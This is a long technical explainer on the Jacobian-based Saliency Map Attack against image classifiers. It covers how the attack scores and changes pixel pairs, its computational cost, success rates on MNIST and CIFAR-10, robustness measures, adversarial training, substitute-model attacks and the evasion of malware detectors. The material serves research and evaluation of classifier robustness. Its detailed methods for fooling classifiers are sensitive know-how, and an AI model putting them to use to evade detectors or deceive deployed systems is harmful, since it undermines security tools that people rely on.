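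1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of candidate pixels and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Change both pixels by theta, keeping their values between 0 and 1.
4. Drop either pixel from the candidates if it is now at 0 or 1.
5. Check which class the network predicts.

The attack stops when the network predicts the target, when the steps run out, or when no candidates remain. The distortion limit sets the maximum number of steps. With 784 pixels, two pixels per step and a limit of 14.5 per cent, the maximum is 784 × 0.145 / 2 = 56.84, which rounds down to 56 steps, or 112 pixels. Papernot and colleagues chose this limit because a higher one added few successes. In a smaller trial they set no limit, so the attack could continue until it ran out of pixels.

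The published algorithm does not address two cases. First, a pixel already at its maximum value starts as a candidate, although raising it has no effect. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* excludes such features from the start. Second, candidates may remain when no pair meets the sign conditions. The pseudocode then has no pair to return, so an implementation needs a rule, such as ending the attack.

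The search recomputes the Jacobian because each change alters the classifier's derivatives with respect to the other features. In the three-pixel classifier, for example, filling x2 makes x3 useful.

### Choices that the search never undoes

Papernot and colleagues describe the procedure as "a best-first heuristic search without backtracking". It picks the pair that looks best at each step and never restores a pixel to its original value, even if later changes make the earlier one unnecessary.

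A small example shows the cost. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the target's logit minus the source's is

−4.5 + 3u + v + w + 3·v·w,

where u, v and w are three blank pixels. The classifier predicts the target once this lead is positive. Filling v and w is enough, because it brings the lead to 0.5. But at the start the derivatives of the lead are 3 for u and 1 for each of the others, so a search that changes one pixel at a time fills u first. The lead is then −1.5. Filling v raises it to −0.5, and filling w raises it to 3.5. The search has changed three pixels, although blanking u again would still leave a lead of 0.5.

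Searching over pairs doesn't prevent this mistake, because a pair's score adds the derivatives of its two pixels and ignores how they interact. In the example, v and w have a combined derivative of 2, while u and v have 4. The pair search therefore starts with u and either v or w, and needs another step to reach the target.

An exact search would be impractical for large images. *RLGPA* (2026) notes that finding the fewest pixels to change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Unlike JSMA, the two attacks it describes, Pointwise and SparseEvo, start with an altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, then restore pixels for as long as the error remains. An attacker could add a similar clean-up to JSMA by trying to restore each changed pixel once. This would take at most 112 extra predictions under the MNIST limit, and in the example it would restore u.

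Attacks differ in how much they can revise their choices. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes GreedyPixel, which orders the pixels only once, using the gradient at the unaltered image. JSMA is more flexible because it ranks the remaining pixels again after every step. Sparse-RS can also undo a bad choice, because it swaps pixels in and out of the chosen set at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. However, it needs many trials because it has no gradient to guide the swaps.

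In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner limit the number of changed pixels by shrinking a set of pixels instead of growing one. Their attack first finds an adversarial example that may alter every pixel. It estimates how much each pixel's change contributes by multiplying the gradient by the change. It then resets the pixel that contributes least to its original value, keeps it there, and searches again with the rest, until it can no longer reach the target. This attack doesn't backtrack either, because it never frees a pixel it has fixed, and Carlini and Wagner say that the final set may not be the smallest possible.

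For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed only about a third as many changes as JSMA. Shrinking the set of pixels it can change may not account for the whole difference, because the attack can also give each pixel any intensity and compares the target class with its strongest competitor. The attack is also slower, although estimates vary widely. Carlini and Wagner estimated that it took 2 to 10 times as long as their optimised JSMA. Combey and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one CIFAR-10 image with it, compared with 100 seconds for their weighted versions of JSMA.

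### Two pixels that fail alone and pass together

Few single pixels meet both sign conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search over pairs, in which one pixel can compensate if the other narrowly fails a condition. In their example, pixel P has an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.1. It fails on the increasing map because the other classes' total output would rise slightly. Pixel Q has an alpha of −0.5 and a beta of −6, and fails because the target's output would fall. Together they have an alpha of 4.5 and a beta of −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

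So the attack raises Q even though raising Q alone would lower the target's logit. Whether Q is worth including depends on which classes' logits fall. With ten classes, P raises the target's logit by 4.99 relative to the average competitor, and Q adds only 0.17. Measured against that average, P alone achieves nearly all of the gain, and Q is useful mainly because pairing it with P satisfies the condition on beta. But if Q's −6 comes entirely from the source class, Q closes the gap between source and target by 5.5 and is more useful than P.

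Scoring pairs also changes the ranking of features that pass on their own. The table adds up the alphas and betas of P and Q and of some of the invented features from earlier:

| Pair | Alpha | Beta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| B and C | 4.2 | −5.5 | 23.1 |
| A and B | 6 | −3.5 | 21 |
| A and C | 2.2 | −8 | 17.6 |
| D and E | 2 | −3 | 6 |

In the earlier example, A has the highest single-feature score, but the best pair is B and C. A pair's score also multiplies each feature's alpha by the other's beta, so it is not just the sum of the two single scores. B raises the target quickly and C lowers the other classes quickly, so most of their score, 4 × 5 = 20, comes from multiplying B's alpha by C's beta. A feature that has only one of these effects is unlikely to be chosen on its own, but it can rank highly when paired with a feature that has the other.

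Using pairs also gives the search more options. An MNIST image has about 391 times as many pairs of pixels as single pixels, so some pairs will probably pass even if few single pixels do. Combey and colleagues found that pairs gave better results than single features for their weighted map, although each step takes more computation.

However, searching in pairs can change one pixel unnecessarily. For the three-pixel classifier, x2 and x3 are the only pair that passes when the search uses logits, so the attack fills both, although filling x2 alone would turn the "one" into a "seven".

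### The cost of comparing every pair

With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the work of comparing them.

| Input | Features | Pairs to compare in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |
| Colour photograph, 299 by 299 pixels | 268,203 | 36.0 billion |

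Later steps compare slightly fewer pairs as pixels drop out of the search. Searching groups of three would take far more computation, since an MNIST image has about 80 million of them. Papernot and colleagues mention larger groups as an option but note the added computation.

Small images require only modest computation. Papernot and colleagues made each adversarial digit in less than a second with a graphics processor, though building the map was the slowest part. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), a tool for visualising attacks, also describes choosing the two pixels as the largest computational difficulty and offers a faster variant of JSMA.

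Computing the derivatives also takes time. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) says that the computation needed for a full Jacobian is proportional to the number of features times the number of classes, and that researchers have largely overlooked this. The two backward passes described earlier avoid most of this computation, but they don't reduce the number of pairs. Going from 784 features to 150,528, a factor of 192, multiplies the number of pairs by about 37,000. Storing the scores in a square table of 32-bit numbers takes about 2.5 megabytes for the smaller image and 91 gigabytes for the larger one.

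Carlini and Wagner had this problem on ImageNet. Their network took images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 features, and they estimated that comparing all pairs would take 2^36 operations, or about 69 billion, at every step. That is close to the square of the number of features, so they appear to have counted each pair twice, but half as many operations would still be impractical. They say the success of JSMA "falls off dramatically" without the pair search, but give no figures for that version. They therefore recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet.

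The 0 per cent success rates that Carlini and Wagner report for this attack therefore result from the amount of computation it needs, and don't show how well the full attack would work. Attacks that change few pixels can work on images of this size. Their own attack reached a random target on every ImageNet image, changing an average of 410 pixels, or about 0.5 per cent of the image.

### Finding the best pair without comparing them all

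Carlini and Wagner's reason applies to the logit version of JSMA but not to the probability version, which they also recorded as failing. Because softmax probabilities sum to 1, the best pair in the probability version is the two features with the largest alphas. A program can find those in one pass through the list of features, which for 150,528 features replaces 11.3 billion comparisons.

Removing the pair search from the probability version should also do little harm, because the main difference is that the derivatives are recomputed twice as often. Changing a single feature is better when only one has a positive alpha, because changing a second would lower the target's probability or leave it unchanged. Carlini and Wagner don't say which version had the dramatic drop in success, but this argument suggests it was the logit version.

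Even the logit version doesn't have to compare every pair. Suppose two features, R and S, both have a higher alpha and a lower beta than a third, T. Then T can't belong to the best pair, because at least one of R and S isn't T's partner, and replacing T with it would raise the pair's alpha and lower its beta. An attacker could sort the features by alpha, discard every feature that at least two others beat in this way, and compare only the pairs that remain. This argument follows from the formula for the score, not from a reported experiment. If alpha and beta varied independently, about 25 of 150,528 features would remain, forming 300 pairs. More would remain in a real network if the features that raise the target tend to raise the other classes too.

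### Why each change is as large as possible

Papernot and colleagues set theta to +1 for the increasing map, after finding that smaller or negative values made the attack change more pixels. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, so every selected pixel rises to full intensity in one step. For the decreasing map they set theta to −1, which reduces each selected pixel to 0.

A large step suits the L0 distance, which counts a changed pixel once however far it moves. If raising a pixel by 0.1 helps, raising it by 1 should help about ten times as much without increasing the distance, as long as the derivative stays roughly constant over the step. With a theta of 0.1, a blank pixel needs ten steps to reach full ink. The derivatives are more up to date at each step, but the search may move on to other pixels before the first is full, and each partly filled pixel still adds one to the distance.

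Full steps also make the search shorter. Each pixel reaches its limit the first time the attack selects it, so it leaves the list of candidates and the next step has fewer pairs to compare. With smaller steps, the attack can select the same pixel many times, so a limit of 56 steps may end the search well before 112 pixels have changed. Full steps also produce valid image files without rounding. Image files store intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner note that JSMA uses only the two end values, whereas other attacks have to round their results, which can undo very small changes.

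### Features that an attacker can only add

In some applications, such as malware detection, each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and an attacker may be able to add features but not remove them. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* that a modified malicious program must still run and do its job, so the attacker faces more constraints than with an image. Papernot and colleagues expected attacks that change few features to be especially useful for such inputs. When features can only be added, the search is limited to absent features that the attacker is free to add. It can't use the decreasing map, which selects features to remove. Theta has to be 1 because a binary feature has no values in between, and each feature can change only once. The attack can therefore run out of useful candidates long before it reaches its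 distortion limit.

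## How well did the maps work, and could they predict which inputs are vulnerable?

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early and well-studied network for reading handwritten digits. It classified 99.41 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly. They began with ten test images, one of each digit, and set no limit on the number of changes. By increasing pixel intensities, they made LeNet misclassify each image as each of the nine other digits. Across the 90 altered images, they changed an average of 4.06 per cent of the pixels, with a range from 0.26 per cent (2 pixels) to 13.78 per cent (108 pixels).

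The main experiment ran JSMA on 30,000 MNIST images, 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. It targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, for a total of 270,000 attempts, and each attempt could change at most 112 pixels. JSMA reached the target class in 97.10 per cent of attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32. The success rate was almost the same on all three sets (97.05, 97.19 and 97.05 per cent), so the attack worked about as well on images the network had trained on as on other images.

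The paper also gives an average distortion of 4.44 per cent for all attempts, including failures. That is slightly too high, because the average would be about 4.3 per cent even if every failure used the full 112 pixels. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Lowering pixels worked less well. The decreasing map succeeded in 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts, with an average distortion of 3.62 per cent. This average is lower, but it leaves out the third of attempts that failed, which were probably the hardest, so it doesn't show that the decreasing map needs less distortion. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network with less information to extract. It may also matter that an MNIST image is mostly blank, so it has far fewer pixels to lower than to raise.

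They also ran the increasing map on a blank image, to check that it finds features relevant to each class. For targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result was clearly recognisable as the target digit. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their L0 attack, none of the results was recognisable. So the map finds strokes that belong to the target class, but a network doesn't need most of them to predict that class.

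### Could people still read the digits?

To test whether people still read the altered digits as the original ones, Papernot and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed each person three images at a time and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | People | Images shown | Recognised as a digit (%) | Correct digit (%) |
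|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| Distortion below 14.29 per cent | 184 in both rows | 1,707 in both rows | 95 | 90 |
| Distortion above 14.29 per cent | | | not given | 71 |
| Size of each change varied | 203 | 5,355 | 96 | 95 |

The paper says that 349 people took part, but the groups add up to 461, so some people probably belonged to more than one.

The threshold of 14.29 per cent is 112 pixels out of 784, the most the attack's own limit allows. The figures therefore compare images within that limit with images beyond it, and they don't show that recognition starts to fail at that point. Even below the threshold, people named the wrong digit, or none, for 10 per cent of the images, about twice the rate for unaltered ones.

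For the last row, the researchers varied theta, the amount by which each selected pixel changes. People read the digits about as well as unaltered ones when theta was between −0.7 and 0.7, and identified about 90 per cent correctly when it was −1 or +1. JSMA has to change more pixels when each change is smaller, so an attacker can't simply choose the smaller changes.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they didn't test this. They asked people which digit they saw, not whether the image looked altered. Carlini and Wagner describe the changes made by their own L0 attack on MNIST as visually noticeable, and that attack changes fewer pixels than JSMA. A computer can also detect JSMA's changes. The 2015 paper reports that the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the altered digits than in unaltered ones, although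 Papernot and colleagues had no reason to expect this to hold for other kinds of input.

In their paper on defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues nevertheless treated the threshold as the limit of what people can detect. They stopped the attack at 112 features and cited the 2015 study as evidence that people would notice larger changes. They used the same limit for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which that study hadn't included.

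### The success rate on other networks

The figure of 97 per cent comes from one network. When Combey and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, with the same network design and the same limit of 112 pixels, JSMA's success rate was about ten percentage points lower. They attributed the gap to their network being better. To check, they trained a less accurate network, and JSMA's success rate on it was close to the original figure. The table also includes the undefended nine-layer network from the distillation paper.

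| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Test images attacked | JSMA success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, LeNet | 98.93 | 99.41 | 10,000 | 97.05 |
| Combey and colleagues, main network | 99.98 | 99.49 | 9,949 | 87.34 |
| Combey and colleagues, second network | 99.34 | 98.94 | first 1,000 | 96.7 |
| Papernot and colleagues, nine layers | not given | 99.51 | 100 | 95.89 |

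Test accuracy doesn't explain these results. The main network of Combey and colleagues classified 8 more test images in 10,000 correctly than the original did, yet JSMA failed on it more than four times as often as on the original. The nine-layer network was at least as accurate, and JSMA succeeded on it almost as often as on the original. The last comparison is rough because it covered only 100 images and used derivatives of the probabilities instead of the logits.

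Training accuracy fits the three LeNet results better, since the success rate falls as training accuracy rises. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly may also be more confident, with a larger gap between the source class's logit and the others for the attack to close. This is a conjecture. The networks also differed in training length and algorithm, and three networks are too few to separate the causes.

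JSMA's success rate also depends on how many pixels it may change, so the rate means little without knowing both the network and the limit. Carlini and Wagner set no limit when they ran the logit version of JSMA on MNIST, and the hardest of the nine targets required changing an average of 180 pixels. Many of those attempts would have counted as failures under a limit of 112 pixels.

### Comparison with a stronger attack

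Combey and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly. It succeeded in 99.89 per cent of attempts and changed 24.97 features on average. Nine targets for each of 100 images makes 900 adversarial images, not the 1,000 they report, and one failure in 900 would give the 99.89 per cent success rate.

On the same network, JSMA succeeded in 84.91 per cent of attempts and changed 46.13 features on average. The comparison isn't exact, because JSMA attacked 8,381 images and could change at most 112 features in each, while the paper states no limit for the L0 attack. But the limit lowers JSMA's average by excluding attempts that would have needed more changes. The L0 attack changed barely half as many features on average, even though it succeeded on nearly every target.

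The number 24.97 also looks worse than the average of 13 that Carlini and Wagner themselves report for random CIFAR-10 targets. They normally count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, so 13 pixels can contain up to 39 changed features. If they did so here, the two results may involve changes of similar size.

In the untargeted test on 1,000 traffic signs, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 260,751 seconds, or about three days, while the non-targeted version of JSMA took an hour. The slower attack changed the fewest features, 13.56 on average, and succeeded on 97.81 per cent of the images. The maximal attack with probability weights changed about two more features on average, succeeded slightly more often, and took under two hours. It may be the better choice for someone testing a small network on many images.

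Combey and colleagues also compared TJSMA with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount. They concluded that TJSMA makes smaller changes overall. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was 3.49 for TJSMA and 12.80 for the sign method. But they used the step size that gave the sign method its best results, which on MNIST was 0.75, three quarters of the way from blank to full ink. On CIFAR-10, with a step of 0.05, the sign method had the smaller L2 distance, 2.74 compared with 2.93, but it succeeded on only 88.2 per cent of images, compared with 100 per cent for TJSMA.

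### Attacking a network without its weights

JSMA needs a network's weights, but an attacker who lacks them can train a substitute. In another experiment on traffic signs, Combey and colleagues let the attacker see only the real classifier's labels. They trained a second network to imitate those labels, ran the attacks on this substitute, and gave the altered images to the real classifier. Each attack changed a fixed share of the features and didn't stop when the substitute's prediction changed, because fooling the real classifier might take a larger change.

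Using derivatives of the probabilities and changing 1 per cent of the features, the non-targeted JSMA fooled the substitute on 75.3 per cent of the images and the real classifier on 48.1 per cent. With 5 per cent of the features changed, it fooled them on 98.5 and 76.3 per cent. TJSMA did only slightly better against the real classifier, fooling it on 50.3 per cent of the images with 1 per cent changed and 77.2 per cent with 5 per cent changed. Choosing pixels more precisely helps less when the derivatives come from a network other than the one under attack.

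### Which digits are hard to change

JSMA's success rate on MNIST depended on the source and target digits. In 90,000 attempts on test images, Papernot and colleagues found that 0, 2 and 8 were hard to change into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. For source-target pairs with low success rates, the successful attempts also needed more changes.

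The researchers tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that hard source-target pairs needed more changes before the network stopped predicting the source class. After that, all pairs needed a similar number of further changes to reach the target. The researchers linked the difference to the network being more confident about some source classes than others. That can explain why an 8 is hard to change, but not why a 1 is a hard target whatever the source.

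Part of the pattern may arise because this attack could only add ink, and ones and sevens use little of it. Adding strokes to a one can produce most other digits, but adding strokes to an eight won't make it look like a one. If so, the difficulty comes partly from the attack rather than the network, and the decreasing map might show the opposite pattern. The paper doesn't report results by class for that map.

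### Hardness

To combine success rate and distortion in one number, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of a pair of classes, with source s and target t, as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. In practice, they ran the attack with nine limits on distortion, from 0.3 to 38.3 per cent, and recorded the success rate and average distortion for each. They plotted the nine points and added up the area under the lines joining them.

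The invented figures below show the calculation for two pairs of classes, with three limits instead of nine. The average distortions include only successful attempts.

| Limit on distortion (%) | Easier pair: success rate | Easier pair: average distortion (%) | Harder pair: success rate | Harder pair: average distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 5.1 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |
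| 12.8 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.50 | 7 |

For the easier pair, the success rate rises by 0.50 over an interval where the midpoint of the average distortion is 2.25, then by 0.30 over an interval where the midpoint is 3.5. The hardness is 0.50 × 2.25 + 0.30 × 3.5 = 2.18. For the harder pair, it is 0.15 × 3 + 0.30 × 5.5 = 2.10.

So the harder pair gets the lower hardness, although the attack succeeds half as often on it and needs more changes. The area extends only to the highest success rate, so attempts that never succeed add nothing to it. A pair for which the attack always failed would have a hardness of zero. This probably had little effect on the original experiment, because the highest limit allowed about 300 changed pixels and most attempts must have succeeded by then. It would matter for a network that resists the attack, the kind for which a defender would most want to measure hardness.

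The formula also gives the easiest images the most weight, because each average includes all the images that succeeded under lower limits. If the limits are very closely spaced, an image's weight is −log u, where u is the share of images that need no more changes than it does. The median image has a weight of 0.69, and one harder than 90 per cent of the others has a weight of 0.11. Both problems follow from the formula, not from a published test.

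### Adversarial distance

Hardness is known only after thousands of attacks. A defender would prefer to predict it, and to do so for a single image. Papernot and colleagues tried several complicated estimators and then settled on a simple one that they called the adversarial distance:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a score above zero) / (number of all features).

The distance uses the map from the first step of the attack on image X with target t. A value close to 1 means that few features can help the attacker, so the image should be hard to change. The paper's text describes the distance as the share of non-zero scores, but its formula subtracts that share from 1, and only the formula fits this interpretation.

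The adversarial distance ignores the size of the scores, so it can be the same for two targets when only one of them can be reached by adding ink. In the logit version of the increasing map for the three-pixel classifier, only x2 has a positive score for the target "seven" and only x3 has one for the target "four", so both targets have a distance of 0.67. But raising x2 by a little over 0.25 produces a "seven", while no amount of added ink produces a "four". Filling x3 only makes the three classes tie, and adding ink to x2 as well puts "seven" ahead.

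The distance also doesn't account for how far behind the target is. Suppose the target's logit were 10 lower for every input. The derivatives would stay the same, and so would the logit map and the distance, but the attack would have to make up another 10 points. Papernot and colleagues had found that hard pairs differed mainly in how many changes it took to leave the source class, which the distance doesn't directly measure.

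Taking the derivatives after the softmax creates a different problem. For "seven", x2 and x3 then have positive scores, which gives a distance of 0.33. If every logit is 100 times larger, all the scores round to zero and the distance rises to its maximum of 1, so a network with defensive distillation could look perfectly robust by this measure.

The paper then defines the robustness of a whole network as its smallest adversarial distance over many images and targets. If the derivatives round to zero, this robustness would also be 1.

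The evidence for the distance measure is a visual comparison of two grids. Papernot and colleagues averaged the distance for each pair of classes over 1,000 images, using a version that counts pairs of pixels, and judged that the resulting grid resembled the grid of hardness values. They didn't report a correlation between the two. They also didn't test whether the distance predicts which images of the same class are hard to change, although predicting the vulnerability of single images was one reason they wanted the measure.

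The averages could resemble each other even if the distance were a poor guide to single images. If adding ink rarely makes an image look like a one, few pixels will have a positive score for that target, and attacks aimed at it will also tend to fail. The count may therefore reflect broad differences between classes. A defender could use it as a quick first check of which targets an attack using the increasing map can reach, but it can't show how many changes a particular image needs.

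Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, also studied how vulnerable inputs are, but redefined adversarial distance as the L2 distance between an image and the altered version that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack finds. They chose this attack partly because it always succeeded on MNIST, which avoids the problem that failed attacks cause for hardness. The new distance can be measured only after the attack has run, so it doesn't predict an attack's outcome, and it doesn't test whether the original count could. To save time, Burkard and Lagesse used one typical image of each digit to represent its whole class, so they didn't assess images individually.

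*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also tries to identify the target classes that attacks reach most easily. It compares four measures of the distance between classes, so it too works with classes rather than single images.

### Training on the altered images

A defender can also use the attack to produce training data. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 altered digits to the MNIST training set, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. They report that the success rate fell by 7.2 per cent and the average distortion rose by 37.5 per cent. JSMA still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, whether the 7.2 per cent drop is in percentage points or proportional. Successful attempts changed about 43 pixels on average, instead of 32.

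Combey and colleagues found a similar effect with the three networks they trained on images altered by JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA. Plain JSMA's success rate fell from about 87 per cent to between 76 and 78 per cent, and its successful attempts changed 10 to 12 more features on average. The training reduced accuracy only slightly, and all three networks still labelled about 99.3 per cent of the test images correctly.

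So the attack still produced the target class in about three out of four attempts. One likely reason is that the added images were fixed before training began. Training on them can help the new network resist changes that fooled an earlier one, but JSMA computes the new network's own derivatives and can choose different pixels.

Plain JSMA's success rates against these three defences differ by only 1.5 percentage points, while TJSMA's differ by about 7. The network trained on TJSMA's images appears slightly more robust than the others when tested with JSMA, but the one trained on JSMA's images does best against TJSMA. Testing with JSMA alone would also not show that the network trained on WJSMA's images is by far the weakest against a better attack.

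### Why resisting JSMA proves little

If JSMA turns a seven into a one by changing 30 pixels, then 30 changes are enough to fool the classifier. But if it fails after changing 112 pixels, a solution with 20 may still exist, so the failure doesn't show that the input is robust. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* makes the same point about attacks in general: they can only put an upper limit on a network's robustness, and that limit may be useless if the attack often fails.

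JSMA can fail for many reasons unrelated to robustness. It rejects features that would help, it never undoes a bad choice, and its derivatives can round to zero. On Combey and colleagues' undefended MNIST network, TJSMA succeeded in most attempts where JSMA failed, under the same limit on changes, so most of those failures came from how JSMA scores features.

Defensive distillation stopped JSMA almost completely until a few small repairs to the attack made it work again. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that nobody had claimed that JSMA found the best changes to an input, so a defence that stops it may not stop other attacks.

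A test with JSMA also covers only attacks that change a few features by a large amount. A defence that blocked every large change to a single pixel would not stop an attack that changes every pixel slightly, and such small changes are enough to fool the three-pixel classifier.

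## Can a derivative predict what a full change to a feature will do?

JSMA ranks features by their derivatives, which describe the effect of a very small change, and then moves the chosen features to the limit of their range. This full change can have a quite different effect from the one the derivative predicts. Suppose two blank pixels, M and N, contribute to the target's logit. At intensity x, M adds 0.2·tanh(15x) and N adds 0.9x, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1.

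| Intensity | Slope of M | Gain from M | Slope of N | Gain from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

If the two pixels have the same effect on the other classes, the map scores M more than three times as high as N. But filling N raises the logit by 0.9, while filling M raises it by only 0.2. TJSMA's adjustment for how far a pixel can still change doesn't correct the ranking, because both pixels have their whole range left.

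The map ranks small changes correctly, since M gains more than N up to an intensity of about 0.22. If JSMA used steps of 0.1, it would raise M once and then switch to N, because M's slope would have dropped to 0.54. M would still count as a changed feature. A derivative can also underestimate the effect of a large change, as in the AND network, where the output was nearly flat at (1, 0) although a large enough increase would have changed it.

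### How wrong the prediction can be

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a limit on this error. The true effect of raising a feature from 0 to 1 is the average slope along the way, whereas the prediction uses only the slope at the start. Suppose the slope changes by at most λ per unit of intensity. After a distance t, it differs from its starting value by at most λt, and the average of λt between 0 and 1 is λ/2. So

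|true change − predicted change| ≤ λ/2.

For a pixel with C colour channels, the limit is λC/2, where λ measures the score's curvature (how fast its slope changes).

N has a constant slope, so λ is 0 and the prediction is exact. M's slope falls at a rate of up to 34.6, so the limit is 17.3, but the actual error is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. The error never exceeds the limit but can be much smaller. The limit guarantees that a pixel will help only if the predicted gain is larger than the limit. It guarantees which of two pixels will help more only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their limits.

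The same derivation shows why derivatives are less reliable for attacks that change a few pixels a lot than for attacks that change every pixel slightly. For a step of size θ, the predicted gain is proportional to θ, but the error is at most λθ²/2. Making the step 100 times smaller makes the predicted gain 100 times smaller and the error bound 10,000 times smaller. Attacks that minimise the L0 distance do best with full steps, where the bound is largest.

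Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The slopes of these classifiers jump at some points, so the derivation holds only between jumps. The researchers measured the errors directly instead of trying to estimate λ.

### Predicted and true effects on 17 networks

The experiments covered 12 networks on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. One network in each group had ordinary training. Nine of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist small changes to all pixels. The other two CIFAR-10 networks, sAT and sTRADES, were trained on attacks that change only a few pixels.

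On each network, the researchers ran a search that kept the number of changed pixels fixed, and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they took 64 images that the network had not yet misclassified during the search. They used the gradient to predict how much moving each unchanged pixel to its best extreme value would lower the margin, which is the true class's lead over its strongest competitor. Then they made each change separately and ran the network to measure the actual effect.

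The table gives the correlations before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that pixels with larger predicted effects tended to have smaller true ones.

| Networks | Size of effect | Ranking of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine from RobustBench | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT and sTRADES | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 |
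| ImageNet, four from RobustBench | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 |

Even at the best correlation, 0.28, the predictions account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the true effects. On the five ImageNet networks, the correlation for size ran from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predictions were useless or misleading.

These correlations cover all the unchanged pixels, but an attack like JSMA changes only the highest-ranked ones. For four of the robust networks, the paper reports the average effect of changing the top 0.1 per cent of pixels. A negative number means the margin falls, which helps the attacker.

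| Network | Predicted change in margin | True change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked 0.1 per cent of pixels is a single pixel, the one a greedy attack would choose. Changing it helped the attack, but by only a sixth to a fifth of the predicted amount. On ImageNet, 0.1 per cent is about 50 pixels, and changing one of them made the network favour the true class more on average. They were therefore worse choices than the low-ranked pixels, which had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that the pixels with the largest derivatives also have the least linear effects, as with pixel M.

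### Why adversarially trained networks have sparser maps

The four networks in that table underwent adversarial training, which keeps generating altered images as a network learns and teaches it to classify them correctly. Researchers had noticed that class saliency maps of such networks look sparse, with a few pixels standing out, whereas maps of ordinary networks look noisy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* offers a mathematical explanation.

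An attacker who can move every feature by up to ε can lower a linear score by at most ε times the L1 norm of its weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. Training against this attacker therefore penalises a large L1 norm. Weights of 3 and 0 have an L1 norm of 3, while weights of 2.1 and 2.1 have an L1 norm of 4.2, so the training favours the first pair, which ignores one feature. An attacker limited by L2 distance would do about equally well against both pairs, because their L2 norms are 3 and 2.97, so training against that attacker gives little reason to prefer the sparse pair.

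The paper proves a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the training set and the network grow while the limit on the attacker's changes shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. Training then approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The proof covers a close variant of standard adversarial training, and it doesn't extend to deep networks.

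In experiments with deep networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against larger L-infinity changes gave gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more values near zero. The researchers also measured Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all the derivatives have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. For a small network that separates frogs from ships, adversarial training raised the sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20. Training a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks didn't raise it, as the theory predicts.

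An adversarial saliency map depends on alpha, the derivative for a class that is usually wrong for the image. There is much less evidence about these derivatives. The researchers show maps of one hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball", and the adversarially trained networks again gave sparser and more structured maps than the ordinary network. The theory mainly concerns the true class, and the researchers expect it to cover wrong classes only if the images of different classes overlap enough.

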